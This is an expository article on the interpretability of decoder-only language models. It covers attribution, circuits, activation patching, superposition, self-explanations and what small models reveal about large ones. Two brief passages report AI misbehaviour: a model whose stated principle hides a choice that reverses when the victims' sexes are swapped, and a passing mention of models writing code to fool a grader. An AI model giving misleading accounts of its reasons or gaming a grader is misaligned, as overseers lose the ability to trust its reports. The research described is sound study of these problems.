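# Why large decoder-only language models are hard to explain, and what smaller models can show about them

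## Decoder-only language models, in-context learning and kinds of explanation

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The models behind today's chatbots are mostly decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it. By contrast, BERT, an encoder-only model, uses the words on both sides of a position, and T5 pairs an encoder with a decoder. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by these designs, because a method that suits one may not suit another.

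People design the training procedure, which sets the model's millions to trillions of weights, but nobody specifies the method those weights carry out. Interpretability research tries to work out that method after training. Much of this research uses models far smaller than those in commercial use, so researchers have to ask how far findings about small models apply to large ones.

### From a prompt to the next token

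Take a short prompt that asks for the sentiment of a film review and gives two worked examples first:

```
Review: The soup was cold. Sentiment: negative
Review: We loved every song. Sentiment: positive
Review: The film was a delight. Sentiment:
```

A competent model continues with "positive". To get there, a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each number into a vector, the token's embedding. From then on every position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps of layer $\ell$ as

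$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_0$ holds the embeddings. (The formula omits some rescaling.)

The attention step moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. A softmax function converts the resulting scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the residual stream. At the final colon of the example, a head might put most of its weight on "delight" and so bring information about that word to the position where the model makes its prediction.

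Attention heads in a decoder-only model can't use information from later in the text, so the order of the text matters. In the first line, "negative" comes after "soup", so information about the cold soup can reach "negative", but not the other way round.

The second step, the feed-forward layer or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes information, and feed-forward layers mostly transform it and retrieve facts.

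After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

When there are two candidate answers, it is convenient to track the log-odds, the difference between their log-probabilities:

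$$\log p(\text{positive}) - \log p(\text{negative}) = z_{\text{positive}} - z_{\text{negative}}.$$

The logits $z$ are enough to compute the log-odds, since the softmax uses the same divisor for both probabilities and it cancels in their ratio. With natural logarithms, log-odds are measured in nats, and a value of 2 nats means "positive" is about seven times as likely as "negative".

The final vector in the residual stream is the embedding plus everything the heads and feed-forward layers added, so the log-odds can also be split into one contribution per component. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) added up these contributions for a model with 4 billion parameters and matched its actual log-odds with an average error of 0.045 nats. However, this method attributes each contribution to the last component that wrote it, so a head near the end may appear to supply most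 of the answer when it only passed on what earlier heads had collected.

### Learning from the prompt

Each of the first two lines in the example is a demonstration, an input with its label. In-context learning means doing a task from such demonstrations, with no change to the model's weights. The term comes from the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the ability to predict the correct answer to a query given a set of demonstrations.

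To fine-tune the model on the same two reviews, an engineer would run it on them, measure its error on the labels and adjust the weights to reduce that error. The adjusted weights would then affect the model's response to every later prompt, including those unrelated to reviews. In-context learning changes only the activations, the intermediate vectors of that one run, so the demonstrations have no effect once they are removed from the prompt.

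The two demonstrations probably contribute less here than they seem to. A model trained on ordinary text has already learned what "positive" and "negative" mean, and this semantic prior could produce the right answer with little help. If the labels are invented words such as "foo" and "bar", the model can learn which is which only from the demonstrations. Gao and Gao found that, with invented labels, their 4-billion-parameter model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class and 96% of the time with six.

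People disagree about whether any of this is learning. In an interview for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, Sewon Min used "learning" only for changes to a model's weights, and argued that demonstrations mainly help a model locate abilities it picked up in training. Others have described in-context learning as a hidden form of gradient descent, the procedure used in training. Zhou and colleagues describe this proposal and the objections to it. One objection is that the supporting experiments used transformers trained specifically to learn in context, which is not how developers train ordinary language models.

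### Three explanations of one answer

If the model answers "positive", one kind of explanation points to the prompt. An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the answer. The crudest way to get a score is to delete a word and measure how far the log-odds fall. Gradient methods estimate such effects without a separate run for every word. "Delight" should score high, and the labels in the demonstrations may too. Attributions take little compute and are easy to read, but they leave out everything the model does between the input and the answer. They can also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods turned out to be insensitive to the parameters of the model they were meant to explain.

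Another kind of explanation identifies the circuit behind a behaviour, meaning the set of components and connections that carries it out. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found one in the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Their prompts described a film with an adjective and a verb, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", and ended "This movie is". Nine attention heads were mostly responsible for the behaviour. Some copied the sentiment of the adjective and the verb to the position of the word "movie". Others read all three positions and carried the result to the end of the prompt, where the model produced a word like "great" or "terrible".

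That prompt contained no demonstrations, and a circuit for the three-line example also needs a part that connects reviews with labels. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) proposed that early layers collect information from the demonstrations at the label words and that later layers read it from there. Gao and Gao have since traced a more detailed version of this mechanism, head by head.

The last sort of reply concerns what the components pass to each other. A direction is a vector in the model's activation space that corresponds to some property. Tigges and colleagues computed one for sentiment by several methods, the simplest being to average the residual-stream vectors at positive adjectives and subtract the average at negative ones:

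$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} a_p - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} a_n.$$

Here $P$ and $N$ are the positive and negative prompts and $a$ is the vector at the adjective. Projecting any other activation onto $v$ gives a number for how positive it is. In the first layer of GPT-2's smallest version, five methods gave directions with cosine similarities between 73% and 99%, compared with at most 2.4% for a random direction. Removing the direction from the activations eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying real film reviews. The model may still represent sentiment elsewhere too. Barez and colleagues warn, using refusal as their example, that a direction which successfully steers a behaviour may be one of several representations of it.

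A full account of the answer would need to show how much the word "delight" influenced it, which attention heads carried that influence forward, and what information those heads carried. A high score for "delight" provides only the first of these, and a list of heads provides only the second.

### Ablation and activation patching

Explanations of this kind make claims about causes, and the usual way to check them is to interfere with the model while it runs. Let $M$ be the log-odds on a prompt $x$. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a set of components $S$ as

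$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

that is, the normal log-odds minus the log-odds of a run in which substitute values $\tilde h_S$ replace the outputs of $S$. The result depends a good deal on the choice of substitute.

Ablation neutralises the component by replacing its activations with zeros (zero ablation) or with their average over some dataset (mean ablation). In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both methods can remove more than the information being studied. The activations at the end of the example may encode that the text is in English, that it consists of reviews and that a label comes next, as well as that the last review was favourable. Ablating a head might ruin the answer by disturbing any of these.

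Activation patching is more selective because its substitute values come from a second prompt that differs in one respect. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining such experiments to non-experts, sets the procedure out as two prompts and three runs. For the sentiment example, the second prompt would replace "delight" with a negative word of the same token length, "disaster" perhaps. The researcher

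1. runs the original prompt and saves the activations;
2. runs the altered prompt and notes the new log-odds;
3. runs the altered prompt again, this time overwriting one activation with its saved value from the original run.

If the original prompt gives +2 nats, the altered prompt −2 and the patched run +1, patching that one activation has restored three quarters of the difference. The experiment does not detect the effects of anything the two prompts share, including the language, the format and the demonstrations, because these stay the same.

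Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching activations from the original run into the altered run shows which ones are sufficient to restore an answer, while patching in the opposite direction shows which ones are necessary for it. For example, two heads might each carry the sentiment of "delight" to the end of the prompt, with either one being enough. Corrupting just one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tried only that would conclude that neither matters. Restoring either one in the altered run, however, brings the answer back. If the answer depended on both heads together, restoring just one would not bring it back, and only the corrupting experiment would find them.

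Real models contain redundant components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, and cite a case where the backups compensated for about 70% of what was lost. Interactions among several components are even harder to detect by testing one component at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that, for an idealised class of cubic interactions, patching single sites leaves 30% of the class's dimensions undetectable when two sites are involved and 71.4% when five are.

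### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the model computed. It can easily be plausible without being faithful. In the example, a plausible explanation is that the model answered "positive" because the review calls the film a delight. A model that simply repeated the last label in the prompt would give the same answer, since that label is also "positive". This possibility is realistic, because Gao and Gao found that the heads which look up labels favour recent ones, and that a separate group of heads counteracts the latest label. Shuffling twelve demonstrations left the average log-odds unchanged, but moved them by more than a nat on half of the prompts. Swapping the order of the two demonstrations, or making the last review hostile, would help to separate the explanations, which rereading the prompt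 would not do.

Researchers often call a circuit explanation faithful only if the circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Removing the circuit should damage the behaviour, and the circuit alone should reproduce it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and is seldom sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

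Even a circuit's score depends on how the outputs of the heads outside it are replaced. Gao and Gao kept a named set of heads active at the end of the prompt and replaced the outputs of all the other heads at that position. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than a random set. When the replacements came from closely matched prompts, a slightly enlarged set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the log-odds, while random sets failed. The ordinary-text averages had pushed the activations so far from what the later layers normally receive that the test could not be used to distinguish good circuits from bad ones.

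### What counts as a small model

There is no agreed size at which a language model counts as large. GPT-2 came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and even the largest would now be considered small. Gao and Gao compare "small" and "large" models within a range that ends at 8 billion. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 22,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists it as the largest model with public weights at the time. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size, according to *JFinBench* (2026).

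Parameter counts can be misleading. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, because each token passes through a few of its many specialised blocks. A model described as having 70 million parameters may have most of them in its vocabulary tables, with under 19 million in the layers that do the computing. It is therefore hard to interpret "small" in a study without knowing the parameter count and the date.

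The kind of small model a study uses also matters. Toy models learn a synthetic task from scratch. Gao and Gao trained one with 3.4 million parameters on a made-up language of 48 words and 32 arbitrary labels. The model was small enough to retrain under different conditions, so they could test why a particular mechanism forms. They found that a signal controlling whether the model looks up labels appeared only when the training data penalised needless lookups. However, a toy model has never seen real language, so it has no semantic prior about a word like "delight" for the demonstrations to compete with.

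Small pretrained language models, such as the smallest GPT-2 or the 3-to-4-billion-parameter models that Gao and Gao analysed, have learned from ordinary text and can do the sentiment task in its existing form, so they are the natural place to look for a circuit. Comparing one of them with a much larger model from another developer is less informative, since the two differ in training data and design as well as size.

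Studying a small model from a family that also includes large ones reduces that problem. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* family for this purpose. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 snapshots of each model saved during training. The smallest has 6 layers of 8 attention heads and the largest has 36 layers of 40, so a search through every head covers 48 candidates in the smallest and 1,440 in the largest. Gao and Gao compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Even the largest of these models has less than half a percent of Kimi K3's total parameters.

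## Why large models are hard to explain, and the case for studying smaller ones

Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K3, so anyone with enough hardware could try to explain that model directly. Much interpretability research still uses models thousands of times smaller. Size is the obvious reason, but it accounts for only some of the difficulty of explaining a large model. Several of the obstacles also exist in the smallest GPT-2, so switching to a small model doesn't remove them.

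### Closed weights and long answers

The companies behind the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights private. Outsiders use these models through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text, sometimes with the log-probabilities of a few candidate tokens. They can delete a word from a prompt and see whether the answer changes, but they can't compute gradients, ablate attention heads or patch activations, because those methods need access to the model's internals. The companies' own staff can do this work. Anthropic, for example, has studied the internals of its model Claude to find out whether it handles French and Chinese separately or has a core that serves both. Keeping weights private is a commercial decision that doesn't depend on size, and a company could do the same with a model of 100 million parameters.

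Another difficulty comes from the way the models write. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Explaining the one-word answer "positive" means explaining a single prediction. A 300-word reply involves several hundred, which a researcher can't treat separately because each depends on the words before it. If a model happens to begin its summary of a review with "Unfortunately", the rest will probably be negative. An attribution method may then trace the later word "dull" mostly to "Unfortunately", which the model itself wrote, so the researcher has to explain that word too. The software also usually picks tokens partly at random, so a second run might begin differently.

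Small decoder-only models generate text in the same way, but the problem matters more for models that people use for long pieces of work. Researchers often avoid it by choosing tasks with a one-token answer. Otherwise, they can sample many replies and measure how often a given behaviour occurs.

### The number of components

The number of parts grows with model size, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster. In the Pythia family, the smallest model's 48 attention heads form 1,128 pairs and 17,296 groups of three, while the largest model's 1,440 form about 1.04 million pairs and 497 million groups of three. The largest model therefore has 30 times as many heads but about 900 times as many pairs to test, and each test takes longer because the model is bigger. Heads are also fairly coarse units, so a search through individual neurons would start from much larger numbers.

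Some of the computation that people attribute to a model's size is partly due to the length of the prompt. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) warned in their survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models*, that both gradient methods and SHAP could need a great deal of computing power on models with billions of parameters. SHAP scores a word by adding it to different subsets of the other words and averaging the change in the output. The number of subsets doubles with every extra word, so a 20-word review has about a million of them whether the model is large or small. In practice, researchers estimate the average from a sample of subsets, and a larger model needs more computation for each one.

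### Superposition

Even a researcher who has recorded every activation may not know what the numbers represent. One proposed cause is superposition, which Barez and colleagues define as a model encoding more features (properties of the input, such as positive sentiment) than its activation vectors have dimensions. The directions that represent these features then can't all be perpendicular, so measuring one feature also picks up some of the others.

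Three features in two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1, 0), \qquad b = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad c = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction measures that feature. When only $a$ is present, the activation is $(1, 0)$ and the three measurements are 1, −½ and −½. Counting negative values as zero correctly leaves only $a$. When $a$ and $b$ are both present, the activation is $a + b$ and the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, so the right two features show up at half strength. When all three are present, the vectors cancel and every measurement is zero. The arrangement therefore works well only if few features occur together. This condition plausibly holds for language, since any one sentence involves very few of the features a model represents.

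We can think of the first coordinate as one neuron, whose value is 1 for $a$ and −½ for both $b$ and $c$. Someone who studied only that neuron would see it respond to three unrelated things. Neurons like this are common in language models, but that doesn't prove superposition causes them. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons responded to several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and they still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

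A small model has fewer dimensions in which to represent features, so there is no reason to expect it to avoid superposition, but a larger model probably has more features to identify. Researchers have already extracted millions of features from large models with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break an activation down into a few features from a large dictionary.

### Redundant routes to an answer

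The backup heads that take over after an ablation are an example of what *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls the "Hydra effect", in which a researcher blocks one route through the model and another route does the job. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey on multi-step reasoning, models often use several routes at once even when nobody interferes, combining memorised answers with rules of thumb and more general procedures. A model asked for 7 × 8 might recall 56 and also calculate it.

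A model with more heads has more room for duplicates, which would make ablations harder to interpret as size increases. But small models have redundancy too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* notes that the evidence for a gap between stated reasoning and internal computation comes mostly from smaller models. It extrapolates from these to larger models, expecting the gap to persist at every size because all transformers share the same basic design.

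### Asking the model for its reasons

A chatbot can describe its reasons in plain English, which would make most of this work unnecessary if the descriptions were reliable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested how far such descriptions help someone predict what a model will do next. In one task, a model judged from a short profile whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would say about another patient who differed in at most two respects. It guessed once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

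$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 25%.

The experiment covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. However, all five predictors were wrong after 5% to 15% of explanations. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

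Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter model gave highly misleading explanations 15.1% of the time, compared with 7.4% for its 32-billion-parameter model, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the proprietary models. Even a good score doesn't show that an explanation describes how the model reaches its answers. The explanation can help an observer by stating a rule that fits most of those answers, even if the model reaches them in some other way.

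Asking a model to edit the input so that its answer changes, instead of asking it for a reason, has related problems. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models readily produce edits that would change their answer, but that there is a trade-off between changing the answer and keeping the edit small. If a model rewrites a whole review, it is hard to tell which words mattered.

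### Giving an investigator access to activations

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can look at its activations instead. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether this helps predict behaviour. They built CHIVE, an automated system that samples 30 replies to each of thousands of prompts, most from real chatbot conversations, and looks for unexpected behaviour. When it finds some, an AI investigator edits the prompt that produced it in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

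For example, Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters was given a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 cases, its replies stated that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only one reply.

The researchers turned these experiments into a test with 1,294 items for Gemma. Each item claimed that a particular edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the measured rate had moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had moved by at most 15. An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that read Gemma's activations. There were three such tools:

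| What the agent had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder, which lists active features | 0.812 |

AUROC is the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. None of the tools helped. The same was true when Qwen3-8B was the model under study and when GPT-5.5 was the agent. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the agent, the verbal descriptions reduced its score from 0.793 to 0.654.

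The agents did use the tools' outputs, but these usually mentioned the edited feature and the behaviour, both of which were already in the conversation, and almost never connected them. Among 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues found only three for which the natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement that one caused the other. Some outputs were misleading. In one case, Gemma had filled in the name of a video streamer, "xqc", by copying a default value from an unrelated part of the prompt. The tool's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

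The test allowed the agent to read the model's internals but not to change them. Activation patching and steering were excluded because they would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict, so the test's results are not evidence against those methods. The behaviours were also fairly simple. Anthropic uses similar tools on its own models to study more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer internal representations. In their summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues still recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. Both models in the test have public weights, and neither is especially large by current standards, so better access or a moderate reduction in size would not have fixed the problem.

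The study also bears on whether models have special access to their own workings when they explain themselves. The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself, which gives no sign of special access. Mayne and colleagues had found some sign of it, because a model's own explanations were more useful than those other models wrote for the same answers. But they studied written explanations from models without this special training, so both results can be right.

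### Behaviours that small models lack

Some behaviours are hard to study in small models because they rarely occur there. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to classify a film review and then edit it as little as possible to flip their own label. Llama's 1-billion-parameter model succeeded about 4% of the time and its 70-billion-parameter model 89%. Success may not require much self-knowledge, because changing "dull" to "engaging" would flip almost any sentiment classifier. Even so, the smaller model produces very few successes to study.

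It might seem that a small model only needs more training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a standard formula for how a model's error falls with its number of parameters $N$ and its amount of training data $D$:

$$L(N, D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

With unlimited data, the last term disappears but the middle one remains. At their value of $\alpha \approx 0.46$, the middle term is almost three times as large for a model with a tenth of the parameters. They acknowledge that the formula may not hold to infinity, and it does not show which abilities the smaller model lacks.

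To find out, they trained simple networks on a mixture of tasks, each made up of several features. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance within the task. Suppose a common task provides 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and the features of each have importance 1, ¼, ⅑, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the most important feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features will therefore learn nothing about the rare task, even though it could easily have represented that task if it were the only one. A network with room for five will also learn the rare task's most important feature.

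The researchers also watched this happen during training by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying it in a burst, keeping its overall frequency constant. Narrow networks learned some of the task with each burst, then lost it as updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wider networks kept part of what they had learned and added to it at the next burst.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. One task was to compare two tokens by their positions in an arbitrary ordering of 100 tokens, and another was a form of addition. The tasks appeared at frequencies ranging from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned rarer tasks well enough to handle examples they had not seen.

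To test whether training on ordinary text disturbed the neurons involved in the comparison task, the team also calculated the cosine similarity between the gradient from that text and the gradient for the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, with a spread of 0.09. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged almost exactly zero. This supports the overwriting explanation, though only for artificial tasks and models up to 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues accept that limits on what small models can represent, and large models' more efficient learning from data, may also contribute.

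When a small model lacks a behaviour, the cause may be its training data, and showing it more examples might be cheaper than using a larger model. Researchers could then study the behaviour in the small model, but it might not work the same way as in a large one. The activation-reading tools that failed in the CHIVE test had worked in earlier studies on behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves conspicuous traces in the activations, while naturally occurring behaviours do not. A behaviour added to a small model could therefore be unusually easy to find, and misleading about how a large model produces it.

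### Four premises for studying small models

The case for explaining a large model by way of a small one depends on four premises:

1. The two models share an architecture and a training objective.
2. Researchers can measure the small model fully.
3. The behaviour exists in the small model.
4. The same mechanism produces it in the large model.

Small and large models need to share a design to be compared, and model families such as Pythia make this easy. Outside such families, decoder-only transformers can differ in important ways. Most models in small-scale studies, for instance, have nothing like Kimi K3's specialised blocks. Models can also use different variants of attention, which may affect a circuit more than size does. Training can differ after the initial stage too. Zhao and colleagues distinguish base models, which have learned only to predict text, from assistant models, which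 developers train further on instructions and human preferences. A small base model and a large assistant model therefore differ in training objective as well as size. Published descriptions of the models usually show whether they differ in these ways.

Researchers can also measure a small model fully, within limits. The smallest Pythia has 48 heads, and ablating every head, pair and group of three takes 18,472 runs per prompt, which is practical for a model that small. Ablating every possible subset would take about 281 trillion runs. A small model is therefore "fully measured" when researchers have tested each component and the simpler combinations, on enough prompts and with more than one kind of replacement value.

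Researchers need to test whether a small model shows the behaviour, preferably before they search for a circuit. High accuracy may not be sufficient evidence, since a model that only repeats the last label can also be right. Small and large models may also give different answers when the labels are flipped, so that the demonstrations call good reviews "negative". If the small model lacks the behaviour or produces it through a shortcut, even a perfect account of that model will not explain the behaviour researchers set out to study.

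The premise about mechanism is the hardest to establish, because two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms. Identifying the algorithm can be difficult even in one small network. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Researchers published an explanation in 2023, others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Anyone who had applied the first explanation to a larger model would have carried over its gaps.

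Some evidence suggests that mechanisms recur across models. Barez and colleagues separate weak universality, in which different models develop the same algorithms, from strong universality, in which they also represent information the same way. Similar attention patterns and circuits have turned up in many models, which favours the weak version. Evidence for the strong version relies mainly on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. A researcher might therefore expect a large model to contain heads that look up labels in the demonstrations, but should not expect them to be in the same layers or write the same vectors as in a smaller one.

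Even with this general evidence, each particular behaviour still has to be tested in the large model. For example, suppose a small model collects information at the label words and reads it from there later. If the large model works the same way, patching its label positions should change its answer too. If patching has no effect, the large model may use a different route, or it may have a backup that compensates for the patch, and further tests would be needed to tell which.

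### Working on large open-weight models directly

Because strong open-weight models are available, it may be simpler to study a large model directly instead of a small one. This is already practical for experiments on inputs and outputs. Kalyvas and colleagues ran all their models, including one with 72 billion parameters, on a single Nvidia H200 GPU with 140 gigabytes of memory. Karvonen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters to predict the effects of edits to its own prompts, and it became about as good at this as Claude Opus 4.8.

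Studying a model's internals is more demanding. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 alone would fill 40 of those GPUs. Some methods also require a separate tool for each model, such as a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers using features that people can interpret. Training these transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU-hours, and Barez and colleagues consider the method currently intractable for frontier models.

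Open weights leave other problems unsolved. To show why small models lose rare tasks, Huang and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly with different amounts of the task. Doing this with trillions of parameters would be extremely expensive. Developers also often release only the finished weights, without the training data or the earlier snapshots that Pythia provides. And researchers would still have to check whether an explanation of Kimi K3 applies to Claude or GPT, which differ from it in data and design even if they are much closer to it in size than small models are.

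Running a single activation patch in a large open model takes far less computation than searching through all of its components. If a small model has already suggested which positions and kinds of head matter, researchers can start by checking that specific prediction in the large model.

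## Tracing a prediction with gradients, and what it costs at each size

Patching every component of a model takes a separate run for each one. With gradients, one extra calculation estimates how small changes to every word and component would affect the answer. This calculation takes little compute for the smallest GPT-2 but a lot for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### The backward pass

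A forward pass is the ordinary computation from a prompt to its logits. A backward pass starts from one number at the end, such as the log-odds of "positive" over "negative", and works back through the layers to find how fast that number would change with each earlier value. These rates of change make up the gradient. If $M$ is the log-odds and $h_\ell$ the activations after layer $\ell$, the chain rule gives

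$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{\ell-1}} = J_\ell^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_\ell},$$

where the matrix $J_\ell$ contains the rate at which each output of the layer changes with each of its inputs. For a feed-forward step $h = h' + W_2\,\varphi(W_1 h')$, with $\varphi$ as the nonlinear function, that matrix is

$$J = I + W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\varphi'(W_1 h')\big)\,W_1.$$

The weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ appear directly in the derivative. The slope $\varphi'$ depends on the values of $W_1 h'$ from the forward pass, so the software has to store these values or compute them again. If $\varphi$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the slope is 0 or 1 depending on the sign. An API returns neither the weights nor the activations.

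In training, developers compute the gradient with respect to the weights. To explain a prediction, researchers compute it with respect to the activations instead. (The proposal that in-context learning is itself gradient descent concerns something else, namely what a model computes during its forward pass.)

### Gradient scores for the words of a prompt

A token's number in the vocabulary can't change by a small amount, so researchers use the gradient with respect to its embedding $x_i$. Let $F$ be the output to explain. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, define two simple scores:

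$$S_{\text{norm}}(i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} F \rVert_1, \qquad S_{\text{input}}(i) = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} F.$$

The first, plain gradient saliency, adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The resulting score is never negative, so it can't show whether a word favoured "positive" or counted against it. Gradient times input keeps the sign, and would give each word's exact contribution if $F$ were linear.

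Language models aren't linear, and both scores use only the slope at the actual input. For example, the function $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2. But the function is flat beyond 1, so its gradient at 2 is 0. Both scores are therefore 0, even though $x$ is the only input and caused the whole change.

Something similar happens at the output of a language model. With two candidate answers, the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to the log-odds is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. When a review makes the model almost certain of its answer, the gradients can therefore be tiny even for the words that decided it. Researchers can avoid this by explaining the log-odds instead of the probability, though the softmax functions inside the attention heads can still flatten out.

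Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

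In the example, the input at fraction $\alpha$ of the way is $2\alpha$. The slope there is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so

$$\mathrm{IG} = (2 - 0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\,d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\,d\alpha\right) = 1.$$

This equals the change in the output, and it always does for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

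Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Researchers can use it to check the numerical work, because software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. With three points, at $\alpha = \tfrac13$, $\tfrac23$ and 1, only the first falls where the slope is 1, so the estimate is $\tfrac23$ instead of 1. The mismatch with the known change in output shows that three points are too few.

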